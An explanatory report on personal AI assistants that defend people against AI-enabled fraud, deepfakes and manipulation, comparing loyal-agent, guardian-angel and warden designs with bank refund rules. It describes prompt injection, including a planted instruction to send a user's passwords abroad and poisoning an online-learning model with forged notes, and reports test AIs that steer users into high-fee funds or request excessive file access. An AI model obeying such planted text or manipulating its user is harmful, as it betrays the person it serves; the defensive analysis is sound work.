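# Personal AI assistants as a defence against AI-enabled fraud, manipulation and persuasion

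## What a personal defensive AI assistant is and what it defends against

A personal defensive agent is an AI system that works for one person and warns, checks, filters or acts to protect them from deception and unwanted influence. A few are in use, including a feature on some Google phones that listens for signs of fraud during calls. Others exist only as research prototypes or design sketches. Interest in them has grown because AI has made deception easier. A criminal can copy a relative's voice from a few seconds of audio, and a chatbot can hold long, persuasive conversations with many people at once.

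In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and then she heard what sounded like her daughter, panicking and apologising. According to *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), the man ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to get dressed and leave the house at once. She followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He had promised to free her daughter at a grocery store. When Del Mastro could not find her there, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

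Del Mastro only suspects that an AI made the voice, but the method is well known. Duffy's CNN report, *AI ‘voice cloning’ scams are on the rise*, describes how scammers copy a voice from a short recording, often taken from social media. They can play a fixed clip, type lines for the cloned voice to speak, or hold a conversation using "voice skinning", which changes their own voice as they talk. They can also fake the caller ID so that a relative's real number appears on the screen.

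For this situation, the FBI's public notice *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommends agreeing on a secret word with one's family. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, tells people not to trust the voice and to ring the relative on a number they know. Del Mastro eventually rang her daughter, but five hours too late. A defensive agent is meant to give that advice, or make the call itself, in the first few minutes of the scam.

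### Fraud, deepfakes, persuasion and manipulation

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which AI writes the messages, clones a voice, makes false images or documents, or runs the conversation. The FBI's examples include forged driver's licences, invented social media profiles, chatbots on bogus investment sites and live video chats with supposed company executives. AI also corrects the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give away scammers writing in a foreign language.

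A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that passes as a recording of a real person or event. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Freshfields, has a slightly wider definition that also includes objects and places, if the content "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The term covers cloned voices but not text, such as an email that a language model wrote in the style of the recipient's bank, though that email may well be AI-enabled fraud.

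Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, honest or not. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the term to include both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts, hides its aim or exploits weaknesses in judgment. Deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses concealment in its account of manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or uses emotion to bypass careful thought.

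Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the proposed definitions into accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and finds clear cases that each one misses. Hidden influence describes what Iago does in *Othello*, but not what a teenager does by openly nagging for a new phone, so a concealed aim is a strong sign of manipulation but not a requirement. Threats of violence are coercion rather than manipulation. Del Mastro's caller did use a threat, but it depended entirely on a lie about where her daughter was, so one phone call could have ended the scam.

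Some everyday cases are close to the line between persuasion and manipulation. A car salesman truthfully praises the engine and the mileage but never mentions the poor resale value. His customer knows that he wants a sale and can discount what he says, so this is persuasion. It would become manipulation if he left out something that made the rest misleading, such as a brake recall while praising the car's safety, or if he posed as an independent reviewer. One-sidedness alone is ordinary, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, even used it in the control condition, where participants read cards chosen to favour one option.

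A doctor who shows a smoker photographs of diseased lungs frightens the patient and may teach him nothing new, yet few people would call that manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that the test is whether the emotion suits the situation. Fear suits the risk of lung disease, so the photographs pass, but frightening someone with a kidnapping that never happened fails. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are compatible with this test. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they allow "lawful persuasion" that appeals to emotion as well as reason, provided that it explains the AI system's objectives. Defensive agents have to meet this standard too, because their alarms also frighten people. An alarm about an honest caller causes unjustified fear, even if it is well intended.

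An adviser paid by commission is a harder case. If the client knows about the commission, the adviser is in effect a salesman. But if the client believes the adviser is neutral, the hidden aim makes the advice manipulative even when every sentence in it is true. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based partly on this case, in which an AI broker tried to steer people into a fund with a high broker's fee. An assistant has to infer the hidden motive from the broker's persistence after sound objections, or learn about the fees from another source, because the broker's words alone don't reveal the commission. The assistant may itself be funded by someone whose interests differ from the user's. For this reason, some people want a loyal agent, meaning an assistant bound by design, contract or law to put its user's interests above those of its maker and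 of third parties.

If the high-fee fund does well and the client ends up richer, Akbulut and colleagues would still count a "process harm", because the broker undermined the client's reasoning, but no "outcome harm". The AI Act bans manipulative AI only where it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. So an assistant built to protect someone's savings and one built to protect their judgment would sometimes differ on whether to warn that person.

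Real conversations mix honest and dishonest methods. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good health evidence but also shames the client about their body. An assistant that labels the coach as either honest or manipulative will misdescribe part of what the coach says, so flagging the shaming remark is easier.

### Five kinds of assistant

Defensive agents differ mainly in how much they see and what they may do without asking.

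A checker consulted on request has only what the user gives it, such as a pasted email, a screenshot or a description of an odd call. An ordinary chatbot can do this. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on AI tools for better decisions, calls such tools angels in the pocket, as opposed to angels on the shoulder, because they do nothing until someone invokes them. The checker needs little data. Its more serious error is to call a scam safe, because the user then drops a justified doubt. It also helps only users who are suspicious enough to ask. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected phishing, but a video call full of deepfaked colleagues reassured him and he paid out HK$200 million. He might have asked a checker. Del Mastro, who was under orders not to speak while a stranger shouted at her, probably would not have.

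An on-device monitor runs on the phone itself and listens or reads all the time. Google's *Use Scam Detection*, a help page for Pixel owners, describes a working example. The feature is off until the user turns it on. It runs during calls that could be scams, and when a scam is likely it alerts the user with a notification, a sound and a vibration, and offers buttons marked "Not a scam" and "End call". The phone stores no audio or transcript and sends none to Google. Because the monitor also picks up the other party's voice, it beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes after. Google warns that it cannot detect every scam call, and a user who forgets this may assume that a call without an alert is safe. A false alarm could be worse for a family, if it leads a parent to hang up on a child who really is in trouble.

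Forethought sketches a much broader monitor, a "guardian angel" that would take in keystrokes, chats, recipients and the calendar. It would look for signs that the user is tired or rushed, as well as for outside threats. Watching the user could help in a case like Del Mastro's, since her haste was visible even if the voice was perfect. The monitor's response would escalate from doing nothing to a small visual cue or gentle question, then to an explicit warning and, optionally, a message to a trusted person.

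A warden is a second AI model that reads a conversation and privately advises the user, without blocking anything. In the design that Wachowiak and colleagues tested, the warden sees everything both sides say, and after each turn it either sends the user a short note or stays silent. It never addresses the other party. The user still decides, so the typical harm from an error is bad advice, which may put someone off a good investment or a reasonable request. The warden also needs intimate data, such as what people tell an adviser about their money and health. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest local models as one way to protect that data. An open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run or alter it, can work on the user's own machine. Developers offer some of their strongest models only to chosen users or with some abilities blocked, which is called restricted release.

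A filter screens what reaches the user. It might send unknown callers to voicemail, quarantine emails or, as Forethought proposes, remove social media posts the user would later regret reading. To do this well, it needs access to everything that comes in and a detailed picture of what the user wants. The user can dispute a warden's note, but a filter's mistakes are hard to notice because the user never learns what it blocked, such as a call from a hospital.

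An acting agent can send messages, open accounts or move money for its user. It could have texted Del Mastro's daughter while the man was still shouting. It needs contacts, passwords and access to the bank, and its errors take effect directly. It may block an urgent payment or send money to a thief. It also gives attackers a new target. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a message or page that an AI model wrongly follows as an instruction. An agent that holds the bank password may follow such an instruction at its owner's expense.

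Here is how each would probably have handled Del Mastro's call.

| Assistant | The phone rings | The voice cries out and the man gives orders | She goes to wire the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Does nothing | Does nothing unless she stops to ask | Could tell her to ring her daughter first, if she asks |
| On-device monitor | Starts listening | Sounds an alarm and offers to end the call | Can repeat the alarm while the line is open, but cannot see the transfer |
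| Warden | Starts reading a live transcript | Sends a note: he wants secrecy and haste, so ring your daughter at work | Adds that a wire transfer is hard to get back |
| Filter | Sends the unknown number to voicemail | Has no role once the call is through | Has no role |
| Acting agent | Could answer in her place | Texts the daughter and shows her reply | Holds the transfer until a relative answers |

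If the man had faked the daughter's number, a filter that trusts known contacts would have let him through. On a phone call, the monitor and the warden are nearly the same, except that the warden also gives a reason and suggests what to do next.

### How a language model judges a message

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next, and then trained further to follow written instructions. A designer can have one judge whether a call is a scam by giving it a transcript and a description of what to look for, and the model writes a verdict. It need not have seen that particular scam before, because it responds to general patterns in the conversation.

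Wachowiak and colleagues gave their warden model plain-English instructions that fit on a page. The model should step in when it detects clear manipulation tactics (false urgency, a false claim of authority, guilt), suspicious or inconsistent claims, pressure that grows after the user resists, attempts to bypass established procedures, or a user who is wrongly giving in. It should stay silent when the request is routine, when the user is coping, when it has nothing new to add, or when it would only be speculating. Each warning gives a risk level, medium or high, and two or three sentences with one concrete action.

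Del Mastro's caller would have matched several of these within a minute. He set a deadline, kept her from talking to anyone and then demanded money by wire. The model could detect all of this without knowing whether the voice was real, which helps now that voice clones have few audible flaws. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley whom Duffy cites, similarly advises people to look for deadlines, secrecy and odd payment methods instead of trying to judge the voice.

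The weakness of the method is that a real emergency can sound much the same. A daughter who really is in jail may also be crying, in a hurry and short of money, and may beg her mother not to tell her father. The transcript doesn't show where the daughter is, so an assistant that only reads it has to guess. An assistant can settle the question if it can reach her or get her mother to do so.

### False positives and missed attacks

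A false positive is a warning about something honest, or a refusal of it. A missed attack is a fraud that draws no warning. In the user study by Wachowiak and colleagues, the warden gave both correct warnings and false positives. When a dishonest coding assistant asked for access to a user's entire home directory to build a website, the warden objected that this was unnecessary and exposed all the user's personal files. When an honest assistant asked to read only the website's folder, to find an illustration and a text file, the warden also called that too broad.

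Designers can reduce missed fraud by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. The share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, which is the share of all calls, messages or conversations that are fraudulent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 calls in every 10,000 are fraudulent, and that a monitor catches 9 of those 10 but also flags one honest call in a hundred. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve will be right. If it flagged only one honest call in a thousand, nearly half of its alarms would be right. Forethought expects that people will not tolerate an always-on guardian until it is highly reliable, and this arithmetic is a large part of the reason.

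Researchers measure harm with the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that end in lost money or leaked private data. Counting alarms can't replace this measure, because a person may hang up on a scam that the monitor missed or dismiss a correct alert. For example, a mother who has just heard what sounds like her daughter screaming may tap "Not a scam".

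## The case for giving everyone a personal defensive AI

People increasingly deal with AI systems that work for someone else, and few have one that works for them. Supporters of personal defensive agents want to change that, but they disagree about the main threat. Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a computational social scientist at MIT and Stanford, is mainly concerned with companies and bureaucracies. Forethought focuses on the user's own haste, and Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, on scammers and propagandists with increasingly capable language models. The agents they propose also differ, from a shopping adviser on a phone to a model trained to imitate its user.

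### An agent with a duty to its user

In the SuperDataScience podcast interview *Why AI Keeps Failing Society*, Pentland recalls that his team once asked residents of Washington, DC, what they wanted from AI in city government. To the experts' surprise, people with two jobs and three children wanted a personal AI to defend them against the city. It would deal with the regulations, fill in the forms and find opportunities they would otherwise miss. The role resembles that of a public defender, a lawyer appointed by a court for a defendant who cannot pay for one. These residents needed help because they lacked time, and Pentland doesn't mention fraud here.

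In a talk at MIT, described in Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025), he proposed a loyal agent, an AI that its user owns, that could run on a phone or laptop, and that uses personal data without sharing it. He compared it with a doctor, who has a legal duty to the patient, and argued that existing law contains the duties an agent would need. He also expects the agent to be immune to emotional advertising, because it would look at specifications, prices and other buyers' experiences. He would judge the project by whether people save money and avoid scams, and whether all groups benefit equally.

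Pentland is developing the idea with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products. Consumer Reports' *Meet Your Loyal AI Defender* presents it as a comic in which a superhero-like AI helps a customer choose a product, handles purchases and returns, and comes back when a musty smell appears. The comic is about shopping and upkeep, so its "defender" protects the user more from bad deals and tiresome customer service than from criminals.

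The partners worry most about hidden incentives. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, an account of a workshop at Stanford in April 2025, gives the example of Bob, who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A disloyal agent, like a dishonest broker, recommends the manufacturer that pays its provider the highest commission. Bob probably doesn't get the best dishwasher for him, and he may pay more for it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* lists the web's existing harms, including opaque steering and privacy leaks, and warns that agents could repeat them with more autonomy.

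There is also a political reason to give consumers their own protection. Consumer Reports suggests in *Building Consumer Agency* that agents could strengthen consumers, "especially if we can't rely on regulators". The agents could compare how companies treat different groups of customers and organise collective action. By sharing what they see, many people's agents could show that a company charges everyone a suspicious fee, which one person's agent could not do alone.

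The partners have not settled how much the agent should do on its own. Pentland said on a podcast that people who let an AI tell them what to do have made a mistake, and that for the next several years nobody should let it make decisions, because it isn't reliable enough. He wants an adviser that directs the user's attention. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?*, however, describes an agent that also makes purchases and returns. Consumer Reports rates purchases as medium to high in difficulty, because of the financial risk, and returns as high.

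### Warnings before a decision the user may regret

Forethought's "guardian angel", the always-on monitor that reads keystrokes and calendars, is meant to help people decide as well as they could. People are often less informed than they could be, because learning takes effort, and under pressure they make choices that don't match their considered values. The monitor would step in just before a risky act and offer easy alternatives, such as rewriting a message, delaying it or asking someone else to check it. Its designers would measure success by what users endorse later, giving little weight to momentary impulses. Forethought suggests starting modestly, with a plugin that catches angry emails and tools for firms worried about expensive trading mistakes.

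All of this applies even when no con artist is involved, but it would also help against one. Someone who has just wired money to a thief regrets it at least as much as someone who has sent their boss an insulting email. The recommended remedy, a pause and a second opinion, works without the AI having to decide whether the caller is lying. The caller who claimed to have kidnapped Del Mastro's daughter needed to keep her away from everyone who knew where her daughter was. Having to wait usually does an honest caller little harm, except in a real emergency, so a monitor could reasonably suggest a delay more often than it could warn of fraud.

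Forethought expects resistance because users could find a guardian angel paternalistic, so it suggests presenting the tool as a way to catch silly mistakes rather than to improve human judgment. It also describes a harmful version, the "fallen angel", which constrains or manipulates the user's choices. A system that can recognise when someone is tired and hurried could use that knowledge to protect them or to choose the best moment to sell them something.

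### A model trained to imitate its user

Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, finished his proposal in June 2026. It grew partly out of an attempt to borrow his great-aunt's driveway. Her voicemail was always full, and her daughter explained that this was deliberate. There were too many phone scams, and the great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle calls, so she screened everything through her daughter. Gwern asked himself why he would do any better in a few years, when he already struggled to spot AI-written filler and ignored more and more email from strangers.

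He doesn't think ChatGPT or Claude can play the daughter's part, partly for commercial reasons. Chatbot makers earn money from subscriptions and advertising, and they stand to earn far more by replacing workers than by helping them. He also has technical objections. A company trains one assistant personality for everybody, using averaged human judgments of which answers are better, so it isn't suited to anyone in particular. The assistant rarely asks its user anything, and its "memory" may be only a few notes, such as the city where the user lives. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while people use it. A user can therefore spend an hour correcting a mistake and see it again next week, and an attacker can reuse a trick that worked once.

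Much of what the essay complains about, though, is chatbots' prose. In *Guardian Angels*, a Hacker News thread about the essay, one reader noted that Gwern is a writer who wants help with writing and doubted that this requires a digital twin. That's a fair point about style, but it doesn't address the complaints about frozen weights and divided loyalties, which matter more for defence.

To build the guardian angel, developers would start with a language model that has learned from varied text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. They would then train it on one person's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it could predict what that person would write next. Gwern expects the model to learn the person's values and preferences in the process, because predicting how a woman will answer an invitation, for example, requires learning something about what she likes and whom she avoids.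 He doubts that this takes millions of words, because personalities and moral views seem to vary along only a few dimensions. Well-chosen questions could reveal more than years of ordinary email.

Two features would keep the imitation current. The first is online learning, in which the model keeps training on new text while it is in use, whereas a chatbot only holds that text in temporary memory. The second is a question to the user whenever the model is unsure. Gwern would run several copies with slightly different training and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. If two copies would pay an invoice and a third would not, the user would get a question and the model would train on her answer.

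Gwern draws on research into imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert. Researchers measure a learner's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best imitation its model could achieve. If the expert supplies the right answer in the situations the learner reaches, average regret shrinks as corrections accumulate. He concludes that a guardian angel could act alone more than 99% of the time and ask only a few hard questions a day. That would be plenty for drafting letters, but it is less reassuring against fraud, because an assistant with an excellent average could still allow a single transfer that empties the account.

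With such a model, the user would decide what is worth doing, like the head of a company. The guardian angel would direct other AI agents and screen all incoming messages, including those from campaigns in which many fake sources confirm one another.

### Why a model with one user might resist prompt injection

Gwern argues that prompt injections work because a general chatbot has no fixed user. Anyone can use it for any purpose, so almost any instruction could be legitimate coming from someone. A planted instruction to email the user's passwords to Russia therefore looks like another odd request. He cites hackers who got into prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI for access. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy because outsiders can trick it into using its powers.

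A model trained on one person can check an emailed instruction against what it knows about her. If the email tells it to send her passwords to Russia, and she isn't Russian and does no security research, she has no reason to send them. Her habits would also be stored in the model's weights, so an email could not override them as easily as it can override a written instruction. The model would treat a strongly worded email much as she would, as information rather than an order. If a request were unusual but possible, it would ask her.

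Gwern offers this as speculation and labels his confidence in the whole essay "possible". The reasoning is strongest against requests that would be absurd for this user, which good scammers avoid. Del Mastro wired money because she believed her daughter was in danger. A model that imitated her faithfully would have sent it too, because knowing her values would not have revealed that her daughter was safe at work.

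An attacker could also plant false evidence about the user, such as a note in her style saying that a cousin now handles her money. Online learning makes this worse, because a model that trains on what it reads may keep the forgery in its weights, whereas a chatbot without memory loses it when the conversation ends.

Gwern's first experiment won't settle these doubts, because it tests imitation and not security. In summer 2026 he was exploring a prototype with fewer than 100 billion parameters, to be trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing, including more than a million chat-room replies. He would count it as promising if it turned a one-sentence topic into an essay he could publish unedited. There is some evidence that imitation is hard. In Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, which Gwern cites against chatbots, a class tried to build agents that would vote as their owners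 would. The agents had trouble following their instructions and were poor at predicting how their owners would trade one issue against another. Gwern would reply that nobody had trained the agents' weights on their owners' preferences, but no one has yet shown how much difference that training makes.

Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, has adopted that one part of Gwern's proposal. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, its July 2026 statement, cites him when it argues that a central model whose core behaviour changes with prompts is vulnerable to repeated attacks. Like him, the company wants people to put their values into the weights. But the statement doesn't propose a digital twin or mention scams or message screening. Its examples are a chef, a shopkeeper and Toyota's craftsmen, and it mainly addresses organisations that want to train AI on their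 own know-how. A Hacker News reader called it a watered-down echo of Gwern's essay.

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July (Ghaffary, 2026). The model is open-weight and has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time (MINT Research, 2026). Users could retrain it on their own emails, but few could run it at home because it is about ten times the size of the prototype Gwern has in mind.

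### The shared argument and its premises

None of these authors sets out the whole case for giving everyone a defensive agent. Put together from their proposals, it has five premises:

1. Attackers can now tailor deception to individuals at scale.
2. Unaided human judgment will not keep up.
3. An AI assistant can catch what a person misses.
4. Its makers can make it loyal to its user.
5. It can reach the people most at risk.

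They lean on these premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Pentland and Consumer Reports | Forethought | Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored deception at scale | Need only a milder claim, that sellers and agencies steer people | Does not need it | Needs it, and argues from examples and forecasts |
| Judgment cannot keep up | Need it in the sense that people lack time | Needs it only for people who are hurried, tired or ill-informed | Needs it, and extrapolates from his own experience |
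| The assistant catches more | Need it, and mostly assume it | Needs it, and doubts that current systems are reliable enough | Needs it, and offers a speculative mechanism |
| Loyalty is achievable | Need it, and treat it as unfinished work | Needs it, and mostly assumes it | Needs it, and tries to get it by imitation |
| It reaches those at risk | Need it, and set it as a goal | Needs it for wide benefit, and expects difficulty | Assumes it will follow as prices fall |

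Gwern's evidence about attackers consists of cases and a forecast. One case is a Reddit hoax in which a supposed whistleblower backed up a viral post about food delivery with AI-made evidence. The forecast is that attackers everywhere will soon have whatever the leading companies can build, because open-weight models have trailed proprietary ones by only six to twelve months. This evidence shows that tailored deception is possible and likely to get cheaper, but not how often it succeeds. In his 2025 book *Shared Wisdom*, Pentland instead accuses companies and governments of presenting AI simulations as the truth while choosing models biased toward their interests, so his case for a personal agent would hold even if AI-enabled fraud were rare.

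The forecast about human judgment is based on language models improving every few months while people do not. But people can change their habits, as the great-aunt did when she stopped answering the phone, and so can banks and phone companies. Pentland's version is easier to defend, because a mother with two jobs may have good judgment but no time to read the regulations.

The claim that an assistant will catch more has the least direct support of the five in these proposals. Software doesn't panic or tire, which is some help in a call like Del Mastro's. But Pentland's agent, which ignores the smiling people in adverts, relies on other buyers' experiences, and a seller can use a language model to invent thousands of those. Gwern mentions a "defenders' advantage" that would let guardian angels keep pace with attackers, but he does not explain where it comes from. One reader on Hacker News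 asked whether a successful scammer could have such a model too, and another answered that this seemed to be the point, since a guardian angel amplifies whatever its user wants to do.

Gwern reasons that a model with its user's values and goals is her ally by definition. But even a model that copied them successfully might not be her ally, because many human wishes are about oneself. If it copies the wish "I want to control my money" word for word, the "I" may come to mean the model. A Hacker News reader joked about a twin that decides its owner is an inefficient version of itself. Pentland and his partners instead rely on legal duties and on software built to resist what Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes as hidden kickbacks. This is still an aspiration, and *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a document from Pentland's own project, notes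 that commercial AI providers generally don't accept a fiduciary's duties in their consumer terms. Consumer Reports expects that nobody will trust an agent that lacks their best interests at heart, but Bob's example suggests they might, since his dishwasher works and he never learns about the commission.

The proposals themselves make it doubtful that defensive agents would reach the people who need them. Gwern tells designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month in mid-2026, and would sell it first to chief executives and researchers. Part of the expense is online learning, because training on a text takes a second pass through the model that costs about twice as much as reading it. That at least triples the bill, and running several copies multiplies it again. Gwern also rejects running models at home, because most people don't want to manage a server, and prefers encrypted,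 tamper-proof machines in a data centre. Pentland's agent could run on the user's phone, but would presumably have to be much smaller.

Gwern expects prices to fall quickly, and cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a fixed level of performance to about a third each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a $1,000 monthly bill would drop to about $37 after three years. But attackers would also have cheaper and stronger models by then. A guardian angel from 2026 might not be able to defend against them, so users would have to keep paying for newer ones.

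Besides price, lack of interest could limit adoption. Forethought expects that many people won't care enough to look for such tools. It also suspects that some of the people who would gain most from its AI coach for self-reflection are among the least likely to adopt it. Pentland planned to start with volunteers from Consumer Reports' subscribers, who already pay for help to avoid being cheated. Gwern's great-aunt would not be an early customer of any of these projects, but her daughter answers for her at no charge and can tell a neighbour from a stranger.

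## The case for protecting people by other means

Gwern's great-aunt has a daughter who answers the phone for her, a defence against scams that needs no AI. Many people who doubt that everyone needs a defensive agent want more protection of this kind, such as simple habits, practice and a relative to ask. Others want to make banks, phone networks and online platforms responsible for protecting people, since these companies deal with many victims at once and can stop a payment or close an account.

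### Making companies pay

A personal assistant sees only the scams that reach its user, but a bank can see that twenty strangers have paid into the same new account this week and freeze it before more people do. Criminals need such "mule" accounts to receive stolen money and move it on. A bank that loses nothing when the money disappears has little financial reason to look for them, and supporters of mandatory refunds want to give banks that reason. Refunds also help people who are trusting, busy or bad with phones, because a victim doesn't have to install anything or spot the scam in time.

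The UK has tried this across its whole banking system. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), the victim's bank normally has five business days to pay, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100. It can refuse customers who did not take enough care, for example by disregarding relevant warnings, unless they were vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect themselves. The rules exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and international payments, so they would not have covered Del Mastro, who wired her money to Mexico.

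Charging the receiving bank was the larger change. Many big banks already refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, but the banks where the thieves held accounts generally paid nothing. After the change, the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their transaction value cut it by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, which may explain part of the difference, but interviews with the firms suggest the rules also contributed. At one firm, the chief executive led a review because of the new costs. The firm then added machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about half its forecast.

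Across the market, the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Because the rules took effect at every firm at once, Frontier Economics had no comparison group and concludes only that the rules caused at least part of the fall. Victims got back 65% of the money they lost, up from 54%, but the share ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another.

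To achieve these gains, firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and compliance. Meanwhile, annual losses to scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused that whole increase, by pushing criminals towards payments the rules don't cover, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics still expects an overall benefit, because it thinks AI and the growth of online payments would have increased fraud without the rules.

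Figures from the banks' trade association, UK Finance, are less encouraging. It recorded a 19% rise in APP losses in 2025, to £576.4 million (Seers, 2026, for Reuters). Losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Frontier Economics attributes the 2025 rise largely to timing. UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of those cases began before the rules took effect.

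Timing explains less of the 2026 rise. The number of cases also grew by 25%, and about 69% of them were purchase scams, where buyers usually learn quite soon that the goods aren't coming. But UK Finance also counts payments abroad, and the number of claims under the rules has held steady, according to the PSR (2026), so much of the growth may be in fraud the rules don't cover.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024 according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024), makes companies pay only if they have failed in a duty. A diagram from IMDA, the country's telecoms and media regulator, shows that the bank pays if it breached any of its duties. These include fraud surveillance, according to the law firm Reed Smith. If the bank met all its duties but the phone company breached one of its own, such as filtering text messages for scams, the phone company pays.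 If both met all their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework. A Singaporean bank can therefore avoid paying by meeting a list of duties, whereas a British bank pays even when it has done nothing wrong, so the British bank has more reason to look for new ways to prevent fraud.

The framework is also narrower. It covers phishing, in which someone impersonates a legitimate organisation to obtain a customer's details, but only for what IMDA (2023) calls "unauthorised transactions". According to Deloitte, it excludes scams that use malware. Del Mastro made her transfers herself, so she would have had no claim in Singapore either.

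Australia's framework goes further by including platforms. In May 2026 the government designated parts of the banking, telecoms and digital platform sectors, which will have to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Companies that fail to do so will face penalties of up to $50 million per contravention, and victims will be able to sue them (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026). The government also proposed automatic compensation for verified losses below AUD 3,000, without a full investigation. The first rules took effect on 1 September 2026, but the codes that contain the detailed duties will start no earlier than 31 March 2027 (Australian Treasury, 2026), so they have had no effect on losses yet.

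Platforms matter because so much fraud starts there. In the first half of 2026, 58% of the UK's APP cases began on online platforms and 16% on phone networks, although each accounted for a third of the money lost. The refund rules charge only payment firms. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance complains that refunds help victims without stopping fraud, and it wants platforms to verify sellers and contribute to the cost of prevention. Banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost, but the PSR agrees that technology and phone companies must play their part. The PSR plans to consult on its rules in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

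### What companies cannot see

*Scams Were Already Awful. Then They Got AI* (2026), an article from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes a scam that would have been hard for any company to catch. Abigail, a woman in Southern California, met "Steve" on Facebook and fell in love with him. They moved to WhatsApp and began planning to buy a beach house. At his urging she sold her condo for $350,000, though similar homes nearby were worth about $550,000. She was about to send him $70,000 when her daughter Vivian pressed her for answers. Abigail showed her a video of Steve, and Vivian recognised it as a deepfake. By then Abigail had sent more than $81,000 in money orders, cash, Bitcoin, Zelle transfers and gift cards.

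Each company saw only part of the fraud. A bank could have questioned the Zelle transfers, but a cash withdrawal looks the same whether or not the man it is meant for exists, and the condo was sold to a real buyer. The courtship took place in the messages, and an assistant on Abigail's phone could have read all of them and seen requests for money alongside promises of a life together.

R Street concludes that regulators can't revise their rules often enough to keep up with criminals, but defensive technology can adapt. This is a fair objection to lists of required measures like Singapore's, but a weaker one to Britain's refund rules, which don't prescribe any technique. A bank that has to refund victims of a new kind of scam has a reason to study it.

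The UK's banks are also limited because they usually have to persuade the customer not to pay. Frontier Economics reports that on-screen warnings were often not enough, and specialist staff had to speak to people directly to "break the spell". Someone who has planned a future with the recipient may well insist on paying. Once the money had been sent, victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

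Political persuasion involves no payment, so if a chatbot talks a voter into a false belief about a candidate, there is no transfer to hold or refund. The company that runs the chatbot can read the conversation, but it may have designed the persuasion or sold the service to whoever did.

### Call-backs, code words and relatives

Hanging up and calling back works because dialling a relative's number rings the relative's own phone, even if the scammer faked that number on the first call. A code word requires the caller to know something that isn't in any recording of the relative's voice. It is safer than a question about the family, because the names of cousins and pets are often on social media. Neither method gets worse as voice clones improve, and both are free.

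For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. Many participants already used methods like these, often on the advice of younger relatives. One let unknown callers leave a message, as a grandson had suggested. Another would ask a suspicious caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, and then ring that person. A third asked a caller for his name, and he replied, "grandma, you don't know my name?" When she said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, he hung up.

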